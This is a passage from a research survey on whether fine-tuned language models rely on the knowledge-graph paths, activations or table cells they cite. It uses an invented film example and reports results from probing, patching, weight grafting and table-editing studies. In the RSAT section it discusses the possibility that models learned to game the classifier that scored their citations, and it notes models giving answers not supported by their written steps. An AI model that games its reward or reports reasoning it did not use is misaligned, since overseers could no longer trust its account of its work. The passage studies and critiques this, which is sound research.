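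Rewarding overlap with the gold graph made no measurable difference to accuracy. Qwen3-4B's graphs scored 43.88% on GSM8k+ with the reward and 44.00% without it, and scores varied by about a point between training runs. The experiment didn't measure whether the reward affected F_Strong, but it shows that a model can learn to write correct graphs without being rewarded for resembling the gold graph.

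Fine-tuning on reference steps doesn't make the steps necessary, even for iGSM. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on iGSM problems, each paired with the worked solution to a different problem. The models never wrote a valid solution, but they answered 82% of problems correctly at the difficulty levels used in training. They answered nearly all problems with up to four operations correctly, but only about 20% of those with fifteen. The study shows that models can often answer short problems without valid steps, but it doesn't test whether models trained on the right solutions use the steps they write.

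### From arithmetic to knowledge graphs

Fine-tuning on arithmetic and fine-tuning on knowledge graphs both teach a model to write a reference structure and then an answer, and in both cases the model may get the answer from something other than the structure it wrote. The arithmetic results are therefore good evidence that a model fine-tuned on reference structures can write a correct structure and then state an answer that doesn't match it, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens with knowledge graphs.

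The main difference is that getting a number from a computation graph takes calculation, while a complete knowledge-graph path already contains the answer. Difficulty is therefore a much weaker explanation for failing the test with a knowledge-graph path, but the test is also easier to pass because the model can copy the last entity. Copying is a realistic concern, since Li and colleagues found that two Qwen models given only the final line of the reasoning came within two points of their accuracy with all of it.

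An edit test for paths should therefore end the edited path at Porto, so that the model has to find the country in the graph. An answer of "Portugal" would then show that the answer depended on the bridge entity. A second edit, from Lodz to Krakow, would check that the answer stays the same when the new city is in the same country. These edits would not test the first hop unless the experimenter also changed the director.

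There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind on a model fine-tuned for knowledge-graph question answering. Related studies change or check something else:

- *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) gives the fine-tuned Reasoning on Graphs model extra relation paths after altering the questions. The paths recover most of the lost accuracy, so the answers respond to them, but none of the paths implies a known different answer.
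- *When to Trust* (2026) alters retrieved graph paths to judge how far to trust an answer, and leaves the model's own written path alone.
- *KG-TRACES* (2025) trains a model on paths and has another model check whether its claims have support in the paths it received, which tests grounding.

The nearest result is in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, where Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained GPT-2 on ProsQA, a small artificial task in which the model reads a graph described in sentences and decides which of two nodes can be reached. They then changed one link so that the other node became the right answer. A model trained to write its steps switched to the new answer in 72.5% of the cases it had originally got right, while a model trained to answer directly switched in 0.3%. Because they edited the supplied graph rather than the written steps, the experiment can't show that the first model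 used those steps, though the contrast suggests that writing them helped.

A third model learned to replace its written steps, one at a time, with internal vectors. Over ten epochs, its accuracy rose steadily from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of correct answers that switched after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

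## Probes of the model's internal activations

When a model carries its intermediate steps in internal vectors, as the third GPT-2 model that Jin and colleagues trained does, an experimenter has no written path to edit but can look for the steps in the model's activations. For the Glass Harbour question, an internal test would have to show that the activations represent Ana Ruiz while the model processes the question, and that the answer depends on this representation.

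Word order in the prompt affects how easily a probe can separate the bridge entity from the answer. In "The director of Glass Harbour was born in the country of", the bridge entity is the director, who is mentioned before the request for a country. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Harbour" can't depend on that request. If the prompt began "In which country", those activations could already encode the answer, "Poland".

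### Three methods applied to Ana Ruiz

A linear probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on a model's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed:

1. Run the model on prompts about many films, including several by Ana Ruiz. After one layer, say layer 12, save the activation vector h at the last token of each film's title.
2. Label each vector with the film's director.
3. Train a matrix W and an offset b so that softmax(Wh + b) gives a high probability to the right director.
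4. Test the probe on films it hasn't seen, including Glass Harbour, and repeat for other layers.

If the probe picks Ana Ruiz for Glass Harbour, layer 12 contains information about the director that a weighted sum can extract.

Reading a layer through the output vocabulary, a method known as the logit lens, needs no training. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix, W_U, that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

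```
probability of each token at layer l = softmax(W_U × norm(h_l))
```

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. The experimenter checks at which layer, if any, "Ana" becomes probable at the word "Harbour". This check is limited because many names begin with "Ana" and because early layers may store information in a form that W_U can't decode. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two refinements. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the J-lens uses the average effect that changes in a layer have on the top layer. Another method, Patchscopes, copies the activation into a placeholder in a different prompt and has the model describe it in words.

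These methods show what the activations contain. To test whether the answer depends on it, the experimenter can use activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The director of Silver Canal" and save the activation at "Canal" after layer 12. (Silver Canal is another invented film, by Tomás Reis, who was born in Porto.)
2. Run the model on the Glass Harbour prompt, but replace the activation at "Harbour" with the saved one.
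3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer changes from "Poland" to "Portugal".
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

Self-patching is a variant of this that moves a model's own activations between layers. An answer of "Portugal" would show that the copied activation affects the answer, but the activation at "Canal" may represent the film as well as its director. Two more invented films help to separate the film's effect from the director's. The table shows what the model should answer if it uses the director that the copied activation represents.

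| Film that supplies the activation | "…was born in the country of" | "…was born in the city of" |
|---|---|---|
| Silver Canal, by Tomás Reis | Portugal | Porto |
| Night Ferry, by Ana Ruiz but produced in France | Poland | Lodz |
| Winter Coast, by Jan Wolski, who was born in Krakow | Poland | Krakow |

If the Night Ferry activation leads to "France", the model is using the *produced in* shortcut. Winter Coast and Glass Harbour have the same answer, "Poland", but different bridge entities, so only the question about the city can show which director the model is using.

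### Information that is readable but unused

*PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Failing to find the bridge entity among the top-ranked tokens is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, and finding it there doesn't show that the model uses it.

A probe's success can also be an artefact of the method. Few directors have enough films for the experimenter to hold some back, so the probe may have to be tested on familiar films in new wordings. It could then succeed by learning which name goes with which title. To check for this, the experimenter assigns each film a random director, the same one in every wording, and trains a second probe on these labels. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the first probe's success is only weak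 evidence that the model's activations encode the director.

A second control uses an untrained model with random weights. This model has learned nothing about films, so a probe that works on its activations must be relying on the words in the prompt. The third control uses questions like the one about Winter Coast. If the probe can recover "Ana Ruiz" just as well from the activations on those questions, its result may reflect information about Poland, or films in general, rather than the director of Glass Harbour.

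*Silent Dissent* (2026) builds a similar comparison into its score:

```
score = hit@100(bridge entity) − hit@100(control entity)
```

A hit means that the first token of one of the main words in the entity's name is among the 100 most probable tokens. The score is an average over several layers. Subtracting the control removes hits that any name of that kind would get.

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, measured separately how readable the information is and whether the model uses it. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on symbolic triples and on two-hop combinations of some of them. The table shows how often the logit lens identified the bridge entity at the fifth of the model's eight layers.

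| Stage of training | New questions the model can answer | Bridge readable: first hop also seen in combinations | Bridge readable: first hop seen only alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Almost none | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| First generalisation | Both hops seen in other combinations | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Second generalisation | Also those whose first hop was seen only alone | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The bridge entity was already readable 92.1% of the time while the model could do little more than repeat its training answers. To test whether the model used it, Ye and colleagues copied the bridge activation into a question with a different second relation. They counted a success only if the model gave the answer that followed from the copied entity and the new relation. In the Glass Harbour example, if they copied the activation for Ana Ruiz into a question about another director's year of birth,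 the model would have to answer with the year Ana Ruiz was born. This almost never worked during memorisation but did work after the model had learned to generalise.

Training on single facts explains the early readability. A model trained on (Glass Harbour, *directed by*, Ana Ruiz) learns to output "Ana Ruiz" after the film and the relation. A two-hop question begins with the same film and relation, so the activation at that point is identical. The same should apply to a language model fine-tuned on triples if the prompt begins like its training examples. Being able to read "Ana Ruiz" from the activation would then show that the model had stored the first fact, which is easier to test with a one-hop question.

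Later, activations for different questions that led to the same bridge entity became more alike, and accuracy on new questions rose. Ye and colleagues consider this similarity necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also learn the second hop.

Zhang and colleagues obtained similar results with patching. They replaced the activation for a bridge entity with one from a different fact about the same entity, much as Night Ferry replaces Glass Harbour above. As the model's accuracy on new questions rose, it kept the right answer more often after this swap. Inserting random noise instead lowered performance, so the model wasn't ignoring that position. They also blocked the second relation from drawing on the bridge entity's position. Doing this in the upper three layers reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero, while doing it in lower layers had almost no effect. Single facts depended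 almost entirely on the lower layers. These tests are good evidence that the trained model's upper layers use the bridge entity to look up the second fact.

Zhang and colleagues found that, early in training, the final answer was readable before the bridge entity had clearly formed, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers directly. This finding seems to conflict with the 92.1% above. The two groups used different measures and may have looked at different moments in training, but both concluded that the model wasn't yet using the bridge entity.

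### Early evidence from Llama 2

An influential early study of ordinary language models is from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They tested three Llama 2 models, with no fine-tuning on graphs, on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity here is Stevie Wonder. They used two measures:

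```
entity recall = log(logit-lens probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name)

consistency   = − ½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)
```

They calculated entity recall at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". In the second formula, p₂ is the model's next-token distribution for the two-hop prompt, and p₁ is its distribution for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". H is the cross-entropy, which is higher when two distributions differ, so higher consistency means the model completes the two prompts more similarly.

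For the first hop, they compared the prompt with one about a different song, such as "Thriller", or a different relation, such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They counted how often entity recall was higher for the original prompt. For the second hop, they changed the activation slightly in the direction that most increased recall of Stevie Wonder, and counted how often consistency increased. Each would happen half the time by chance. They confirmed this baseline for the second hop with a randomly initialised model.

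| Model | First hop: different song | First hop: different relation | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not the second. Results also varied greatly between the 52 question types. The second-hop figure was 82% to 89% for questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem. Yang and colleagues call the overall evidence substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second.

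These figures may still overstate the evidence, because each comes from whichever layer gave the highest value, and both measures count the direction of a change regardless of its size. For the 7B model, the 71% occurs in the last layer, where the activation can no longer affect the answer because no later layer can use it. The second-hop figure peaks one layer earlier.

In the 7B model, both tests succeeded together for at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But the figure would be about 45% (0.71 × 0.64) even if the two results were independent, so it adds little evidence that a model which recalls the bridge entity goes on to use it. The second-hop test is more informative because it intervenes on the activations, but it shows what happens when recall is artificially increased, which may differ from what the model does unaided.

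Memory injection applies the same idea as a repair, adding information about the missing bridge entity to the activations while the model is answering. Yang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sakarvadia and colleagues, who tried to improve multi-hop accuracy this way, assuming that errors occur because the model fails to recall the bridge entity. A successful injection shows that the model can use information about Stevie Wonder when it is supplied, but not that it had already recalled him. If the injection fails, the second hop may be the problem.

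### What later studies found

The original prompts could contain shortcuts, because pretraining text may mention the first entity and the answer together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove these by keeping only questions whose first entity and answer never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded answers that a model could guess from only part of the question. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o combined facts it knew 7.6% of the time without writing out its reasoning and 92.8% of the time with written reasoning. Averaged across models, the success rate without written reasoning was about a third of that on a comparable set with the shortcuts left in.

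The total is low mainly because the bridge entity is a year in about 96% of the 7,232 questions. GPT-4o succeeded on only 5.7% of those, compared with 84.5% of the questions where the bridge entity was a country. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, Yang and colleagues found that the bridge entity was also readable more often when it was a country. This fits the idea that models need to represent the bridge entity, but countries and years differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't change the representation to test its effect.

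Activation readings are harder to interpret for questions with more hops. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. If a model worked through the hops in order, each bridge entity should become readable before the answer. This happened on two-hop questions. On four-hop questions, however, Llama 3's final answer became readable at layer 4.24 on average at the end of the question, while the first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.61 at the end of the subject's name.

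Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls several likely entities at once and that later layers select among them. An early answer could also come from a shortcut, a direct association between the subject and the answer. They selected questions for which the model answered every hop correctly, but this doesn't rule out a shortcut. Patchscopes readings from early layers are also noisy, though Liu and colleagues filtered their results to reduce the noise.

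Training at a moderate scale doesn't reliably produce the skill either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a very simple two-hop task. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Without written reasoning, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The larger models in *ImplicitHop* scored 100% on two-hop chains given in the prompt, so this limit doesn't apply to all language models.

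More recently, Anthropic reports that the patterns it reads with the J-lens in its Claude models causally affect their performance on reasoning tasks. Once "France" appears among these patterns, for example, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. Multi-hop reasoning requires the model to reuse a bridge entity in this way. But Anthropic also reports that these patterns are not involved in recalling simple facts, so a failure to find Ana Ruiz with the J-lens wouldn't show that the model lacks the fact.

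### Attention and alignment over graphs and tables

The studies above concern facts stored in a model's weights, whereas Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, examined a model with the relevant triples in its prompt. They used Llama 2 7B Chat without further training and gave it 5,000 one-hop questions from MetaQA, each with up to 20 triples written as text. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference exactly or had a word-overlap F1 of at least 0.3, and every other answer as a hallucination.

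They proposed two scores. Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR) measures the model's attention to S, the triples on the shortest paths from the question's entities to the correct answer. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each answer token draws on each earlier token. The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures how closely the activations for the answer resemble those for the triples in E, which contains S and nearby triples.

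```
SSR = average of (attention to S − attention to the rest of the input)
      over all layers, attention heads and answer tokens

SAS = average over answer tokens of the largest cos(h, g) for any triple in E
```

In the second formula, h is the activation for an answer token in a late layer, g is the model's vector for a triple, and cos is their cosine similarity. Both scores can range from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues interpret a high SSR as reliance on shortcuts and a low SAS as a sign that the model is relying less on the evidence and more on its memory.

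They also tested two-hop MetaQA questions and 2,000 questions about tables from WikiTableQuestions, where they turned each cell into a triple. The table shows the share of wrong answers in each group.

| SSR | SAS | One-hop graph | Two-hop graph | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

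The group with low SSR and high SAS made the fewest errors in all three settings, which fits the authors' interpretation. The other results are less consistent: high SSR went with half as many errors on one-hop questions with low SAS, but about three times as many on two-hop questions. The authors conclude that SAS is the more stable signal, but SSR separated right and wrong answers more clearly on two-hop questions. The table results are little evidence either way because the model got more than 80% of the questions wrong in every group.

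On one-hop questions, the correlations with correctness are weak (−0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS) and would account for about 0.3% and 2% of the variation. The paper calls them correlations with hallucination, but wrong answers had higher SSR and lower SAS, so the signs make sense only if a correct answer is coded as 1. With 5,000 questions, even differences this small are statistically significant.

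The larger problem is that a high SSR can mean either that the model attended to the right evidence or that it took a shortcut, depending on the question. For "Who directed Glass Harbour?", the shortest path to the answer is the triple that names Ana Ruiz, so a model that attends to exactly the right evidence gets a high "shortcut" score. The same is true for the director's city of birth, where the shortest path is the gold path. For the country of birth, the shortest path is the *produced in* triple, and attention to the true three-hop path would lower the score.

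Li and colleagues checked whether the order of the triples affected SSR, and found a correlation of 0.88 between scores before and after reordering. But they moved only the triples outside S, so the check can't show whether the position of S matters. SAS has a different weakness, because an answer that names an entity in the prompt may resemble the triple containing that name even if the model recalled the answer from memory. SAS also uses the model's overall activation, so it can't confirm the paper's suggestion that the feed-forward layers in particular caused an error.

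A classifier trained on both scores distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 for Llama 2, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But both scores depend on the shortest path to the correct answer, so the classifier as described couldn't be used on a new question unless someone already knew the answer. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and suggest interventions as a next step. One such intervention would be to block the model's attention to the birthplace triple and check whether "Poland" becomes less probable.

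### Where a fine-tuned model recalls a new fact

Researchers studying knowledge neurons look for the parts of a model that store particular facts. *Steering off Course* (2025) describes an influential hypothesis that facts are stored in neurons spread among the later layers. Feng and colleagues' results with OLMo-7B suggest that storage is more flexible, since the model could learn new facts with either its early or its late layers frozen.

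Fine-tuning makes the question easier to study, because the experimenter has the model from before and after it learned the fact. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, combined the two. For each token and each part of the model, their method uses either the original or the fine-tuned weights:

```
weights of part c at token t = original weights     if γ(c, t) = 0
                               fine-tuned weights   if γ(c, t) = 1
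```

The experimenter chooses the values of γ. Suppose a model has learned from fine-tuning that Ana Ruiz directed Glass Harbour, and the prompt is "Glass Harbour was directed by". The experimenter could use the fine-tuned weights only for the tokens of "Glass Harbour". If the model still answers "Ana Ruiz", it added the new information while reading the title, and the original weights could extract it. If the fine-tuned weights are needed only at "by", the model recalls the fact just before it answers.

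Activation patching overwrites everything that earlier layers have contributed to an activation, so it can't easily show whether a layer retrieved the fact or just passed it on. Grafting keeps the earlier layers' results and changes only the computation applied to them.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, on articles and questions about 1,000 invented sets of film facts. They used prompts that named one actor and asked for a co-star. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere else gave accuracy near zero. In some models and prompts, one of the two positions alone was enough.

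To find which parts of the model recall facts at the last token, one experiment compared a model that had learned the relevant facts with one trained on the same kind of sentence without them. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the effect came from the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model, together with the matrix that processes the output of attention. The model learned to look back at the first actor's name from training on the task rather than from learning the particular fact.

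The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most probable next tokens. The models were also small, and mixing two sets of weights sometimes raised the probability of common words such as "the". When Gemma was trained on Wikipedia articles about 20 real films, the two places together still recovered most of the accuracy, but each was weaker alone.

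These results show where a memorised relation enters the computation, which neither a probe nor a test of recall can show. They may also help explain why models struggle to combine new facts, since a director recalled only in the last layers would come too late to serve as a bridge entity. Nief and colleagues tested only single-hop facts, so this remains a prediction. To test it, an experimenter could fine-tune a model on the separate facts about Glass Harbour and Ana Ruiz, then give it the prompt "The director of Glass Harbour was born in the city of". If the model answers "Lodz" with the fine-tuned weights throughout, the experimenter could restore the original weights at "Glass Harbour" alone. A wrong answer would show that the correct answer depends on something the model learned about the film and uses at that point. Patching in the activation from Night Ferry would then help show whether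 that information is the identity of Ana Ruiz.

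## Tables: citing a cell and using its value

Tests on activations require access to the model's internals. When the prompt contains a table, a developer can instead train the model to cite the cells it uses at each step, since each cell has an address that a reader can look up. But a model can cite the right cell and still take its answer from somewhere else.

The Glass Harbour example fits into two tables if each director's row also gives the country of birth. This is the Films table:

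| Row | Title | Director | Production country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Glass Harbour | Ana Ruiz | Poland |
| 1 | Silver Canal | Tomás Reis | Portugal |
| 2 | Night Ferry | Ana Ruiz | France |

And this is the Directors table:

| Row | Name | Birthplace | Country of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana Ruiz | Lodz | Poland |
| 1 | Tomás Reis | Porto | Portugal |

With tables, a hop is either a lookup, which reads another cell in the same row, or a join, which matches a value in one table to a row in another. For the question about the director's country of birth, the gold path becomes a set of four cells: the film's title and director, and the director's name and country of birth.

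### Four claims about a cited cell

A citation can be right in four senses, and each needs its own check.

| Claim | How to check it | A citation that fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| The citation points inside the table | Compare its row and column numbers with the table's size | Row 7 of Films |
| The cell supports the step | Compare its value with the sentence that cites it | "Ana Ruiz was born in Poland", citing Tomás Reis's birthplace |
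| The cell is needed | Delete it and see whether the tables still settle the answer | "Glass Harbour was produced in Poland", citing the production country |
| The answer depends on the cell | Change its value and ask the model again | Ana Ruiz's country of birth, cited by a model that answers "Poland" whatever the cell contains |

The question and the tables determine which cells are needed, but a model may depend on different ones. For example, a model that takes the production-country shortcut depends on a cell that isn't needed. If another table repeated Ana Ruiz's country of birth, neither copy would be needed, but the model might still use one of them.

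Researchers usually compare the cited cells with a reference set instead of deleting cells one by one. *TraceBack* (2026) calculates precision and recall this way for rows, columns and single cells. A model that cites all three cells in Ana Ruiz's row of Directors, and nothing from Films, has a cell precision of 2/3 and a cell recall of 1/2.

### RSAT: valid citations that don't support the steps

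*RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) fine-tunes six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about a single table. Each model writes a list of steps, each with the row and column numbers of the cells it cites, and then an answer.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces generated by Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 1,000 traces, 100 were held back for validation. A program checked that each trace was in the right format, cited only cells inside the table and had three or four steps. It didn't check whether the cited cells supported the steps, and the paper doesn't list any check that the answers were correct.

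Reinforcement learning follows, with eight responses to each of 500 questions per model and this reward:

```
reward = answer F1
         + 0.3 × share of citations that point inside the table
         + 0.5 × support
         + 0.2 × parsimony
         − 1 if the output has the wrong format
```

To score support, a program joins the values of each step's cited cells into one string, and a language-inference classifier estimates the probability that this string implies the step. The support score is the average of these probabilities over all steps, and a step with no citation scores 0. Parsimony is 1 for a step that cites up to three cells and falls to 0 at eight.

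The paper calls the support score "faithfulness". The table shows it with the answer F1 on 500 test questions.

| Model | Support: supervised fine-tuning | Support: after reinforcement learning | Answer F1: supervised fine-tuning | Answer F1: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.149 | 0.847 | 0.371 | 0.524 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.213 | 0.946 | 0.531 | 0.592 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.977 | 0.576 | 0.619 |
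| Llama 3 1B | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.403 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.269 | 0.735 | 0.546 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.972 | 0.555 | 0.647 |
| Average | 0.224 | 0.826 | 0.497 | 0.585 |

Citation validity, the share of citations that point inside the table, averaged about 0.99 at both stages. Someone who checked only that the cited cells existed would have found the citations almost perfect even when the support score was 0.224.

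The scoring method may partly explain that low score. In an example about a concert tour, the model with only supervised fine-tuning cited 15 cells in one step, covering five whole rows, while the fully trained model cited one date per step. The longer citation is less useful to a reader, but it probably contained the right dates. As the paper describes it, the classifier also receives cell values without column names, so "Ana Ruiz, Poland" would support "born in Poland" and "died in Poland" equally well.

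### Is the improvement in support real?

The same classifier supplies the reward and the final score, and no person has checked the citations. Training could therefore have taught the models to write sentences that this classifier scores highly, even when the citations don't support them. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this problem, but point out that support falls sharply when they remove it from the reward, which they say wouldn't happen if training had only raised the score without improving the citations. They also note that the answers improved along with the citations.

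| Model and training | Answer F1 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, full reward | 0.619 | 0.977 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward without support | 0.635 | 0.117 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.555 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3 8B, full reward | 0.647 | 0.972 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward without support | 0.638 | 0.031 |

Neither argument is strong. A model that games a score will also stop when the score is no longer rewarded, so the collapse fits both explanations. The answers improved about as much without the support reward, so better citations can't explain the improvement. A human evaluation is the necessary next step, according to the paper.

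The reward also has no term for completeness. A model that writes the single step "Ana Ruiz was born in Poland" and cites her row can get the maximum score for support and parsimony without citing anything that connects her to Glass Harbour. Some of the trained models did shorten their reasoning to one step per answer, which would leave out part of the path for a multi-hop question. The authors say this shortening needs further investigation.

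The improvement is still probably more than an artefact, since a reader could check the citation in the concert example much faster. But it is an improvement in grounding, and because the experiment never changes a cell, it can't show whether the answers depend on the cited values. The ablation gives some reason to doubt that they do, because models whose citations supported almost nothing answered just as well. A direct test would change a cited cell, then an uncited one, and compare how often the answer changes to match.

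The paper also concludes that models have to cite cells while they reason, because adding citations afterwards produced correctly formatted output only about 12% of the time. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the models that added citations afterwards had no training in the format, while the RSAT models had 900 examples of it.

Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Table*, reward citations for matching reference cells, which is closer to testing whether a cell is needed. If P is the set of cells the model marks and G is the reference set, their reward is:

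```
position score = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|
reward = answer score × (1 + λ₁ × position score) + λ₂ × format score
```

Multiplying by the answer score means that good citations get no reward when the answer is wrong. The paper says the position reward ensures that the answer comes directly from the marked cells, but a model that marked the right cells and recalled the answer would get the same reward. The position reward had a small effect on accuracy. The score rose from 80.35 to 80.95 on WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark built on Wikipedia tables. The paper also reports a gain on TAT-QA, which uses financial reports, but its results show a slight fall from 79.62 to 79.47.

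### Which edits should change the answer

Testing dependence means editing the table, and the experimenter has to know in advance what a careful reader would answer afterwards.

| Edit | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows or the columns | Poland |
| Rename the "Director" column "Film-maker" | Poland |
| Change Glass Harbour's production country to France | Poland |
| Change Ana Ruiz's birthplace and country of birth to Porto and Portugal | Portugal |
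| Delete Ana Ruiz's row from Directors | The tables don't give one |

A model that has memorised "Poland" passes the first three tests. Stable answers are therefore evidence of reading the table only if the model also changes its answer when it should.

Some questions, such as "Which film is listed last?", have answers that depend on row order, so experimenters usually remove them before shuffling the rows. *FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) used a word list to remove about 10% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of such questions at around 1% on average across the benchmarks it uses.

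### Shuffled rows and renamed headers

Early models fine-tuned on tables depended heavily on layout. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *RobuT* that shuffling the rows of WikiTableQuestions tables lowered the accuracy of TAPEX, one such model, from 56.9% to 45.7%. One likely reason is that the answers in this benchmark often come from the first three or last two rows, so a model can learn to favour those rows. Replacing column names with synonyms, on the tables where this was possible, lowered TAPEX's accuracy from 54.3% to 48.4%. TableFormer, whose design reduces the influence of row and column order, lost only 0.1 points when the rows were shuffled, but 5.9 when the column names were replaced.

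More recent results suggest that the training method matters. Lei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in four ways and tested each version on WikiTableQuestions with both rows and columns shuffled.

| Training | Original tables | Shuffled tables | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on tables | 57.27% | 47.26% | 83% |
| Supervised, answers only | 57.21% | 46.38% | 81% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 72.35% | 57.66% | 80% |
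| Reinforcement learning only | 72.75% | 66.80% | 92% |
| Supervised with reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 75.46% | 68.20% | 90% |

The most useful comparison is between supervised training with reasoning and reinforcement learning alone, because the two were almost equally accurate on the original tables. On the altered tables, the supervised version lost 14.69 points and the other only 5.95. The paper attributes the smaller loss to better table reasoning. The gap could also mean that imitating written solutions teaches a model where in a table answers usually are. Part of the loss may be correct behaviour, since the paper doesn't mention removing questions about order, but that would affect all the versions.

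A change in accuracy can understate how many answers change. *RoTA* (2026) combines a language model that stays frozen during training with a separate graph-like representation of the table. When the experimenters shuffled only the text version of the table, accuracy fell from 65.37% to 57.27%, but only 55.00% of the answers stayed the same. The model therefore answered at most 55% of the questions correctly both times, so more than 10% went from right to wrong and at least 2% went from wrong to right.

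Random shuffles may also miss the worst cases, since a table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible layouts. Dong and colleagues use the model's gradients to search for a layout that makes the right answer improbable. They report that the layouts they find harm performance more than random ones. This measures how much row and column order can harm performance, but is less informative about how often it does so in ordinary use.

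### Swapped values

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, ran a test much like the Portugal edit on linked tables about football. They wrote 214 questions and asked each one about both a true database and an altered copy. In the copy, they swapped facts such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship, but kept every link between the tables. They told the models to use only the tables, but not which version they had. The models were general-purpose, not fine-tuned on tables, and didn't reason step by step.

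| Model | One-table lookup: true → altered | Joins: true → altered | Joins with dates, counts or comparisons: true → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98% → 100% | 95% → 89% | 95% → 89% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% → 100% | 95% → 85% | 77% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98% → 97% | 90% → 70% | 66% → 55% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 92% → 87% | 75% → 43% | 46% → 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89% → 69% | 78% → 35% | 41% → 31% |

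The stronger models almost always used the value in an altered cell when they only had to read it, but all five models were less accurate when they had to reach the cell through a join. A test with only one-table lookups would have missed most of the problem.

Wang and Liu conclude that the gap grows as reasoning gets harder. It did grow from lookups to joins, but for seven of the ten models they tested, it was smaller on the hardest questions than on plain joins. Weaker models had less accuracy left to lose on those questions. The altered copy also kept the original transfer and match records, so some of the hardest questions may have depended less on altered facts.

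The gap also doesn't measure memory directly, because the study has no test without tables and no count of the wrong answers that matched the true database. The authors read the explanations for changed answers and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge. This is better evidence of memory, but they give no count. They also marked the explanation together with the answer, so a right answer with a bad explanation could count as wrong.

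The closest evidence for models fine-tuned on tables is older. Zhou and colleagues had annotators edit each table twice, once so that the answer changed and once so that it didn't. They then measured how often a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right after an edit. A model that always answered correctly would score 0%. On WikiTableQuestions, TAPEX scored 30.0% when the answer changed and 5.7% when it stayed the same, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 model scored 32.5% and 6.3%. Both models did much worse when the answer changed, as would be expected if they sometimes repeated the old answer. TaPas, which selects cells and leaves the arithmetic to a program, scored 16.4% and 3.8%.

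### Removed cells

Zhou and colleagues also removed the cells needed for the answer, or the whole table, from questions that require reasoning over several cells.

| Model, WikiTableQuestions | Full table | Needed cells removed | No table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX, fine-tuned | 52.3% | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| OmniTab, fine-tuned | 58.1% | 12.6% | 7.8% |
| TaPas, fine-tuned | 47.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
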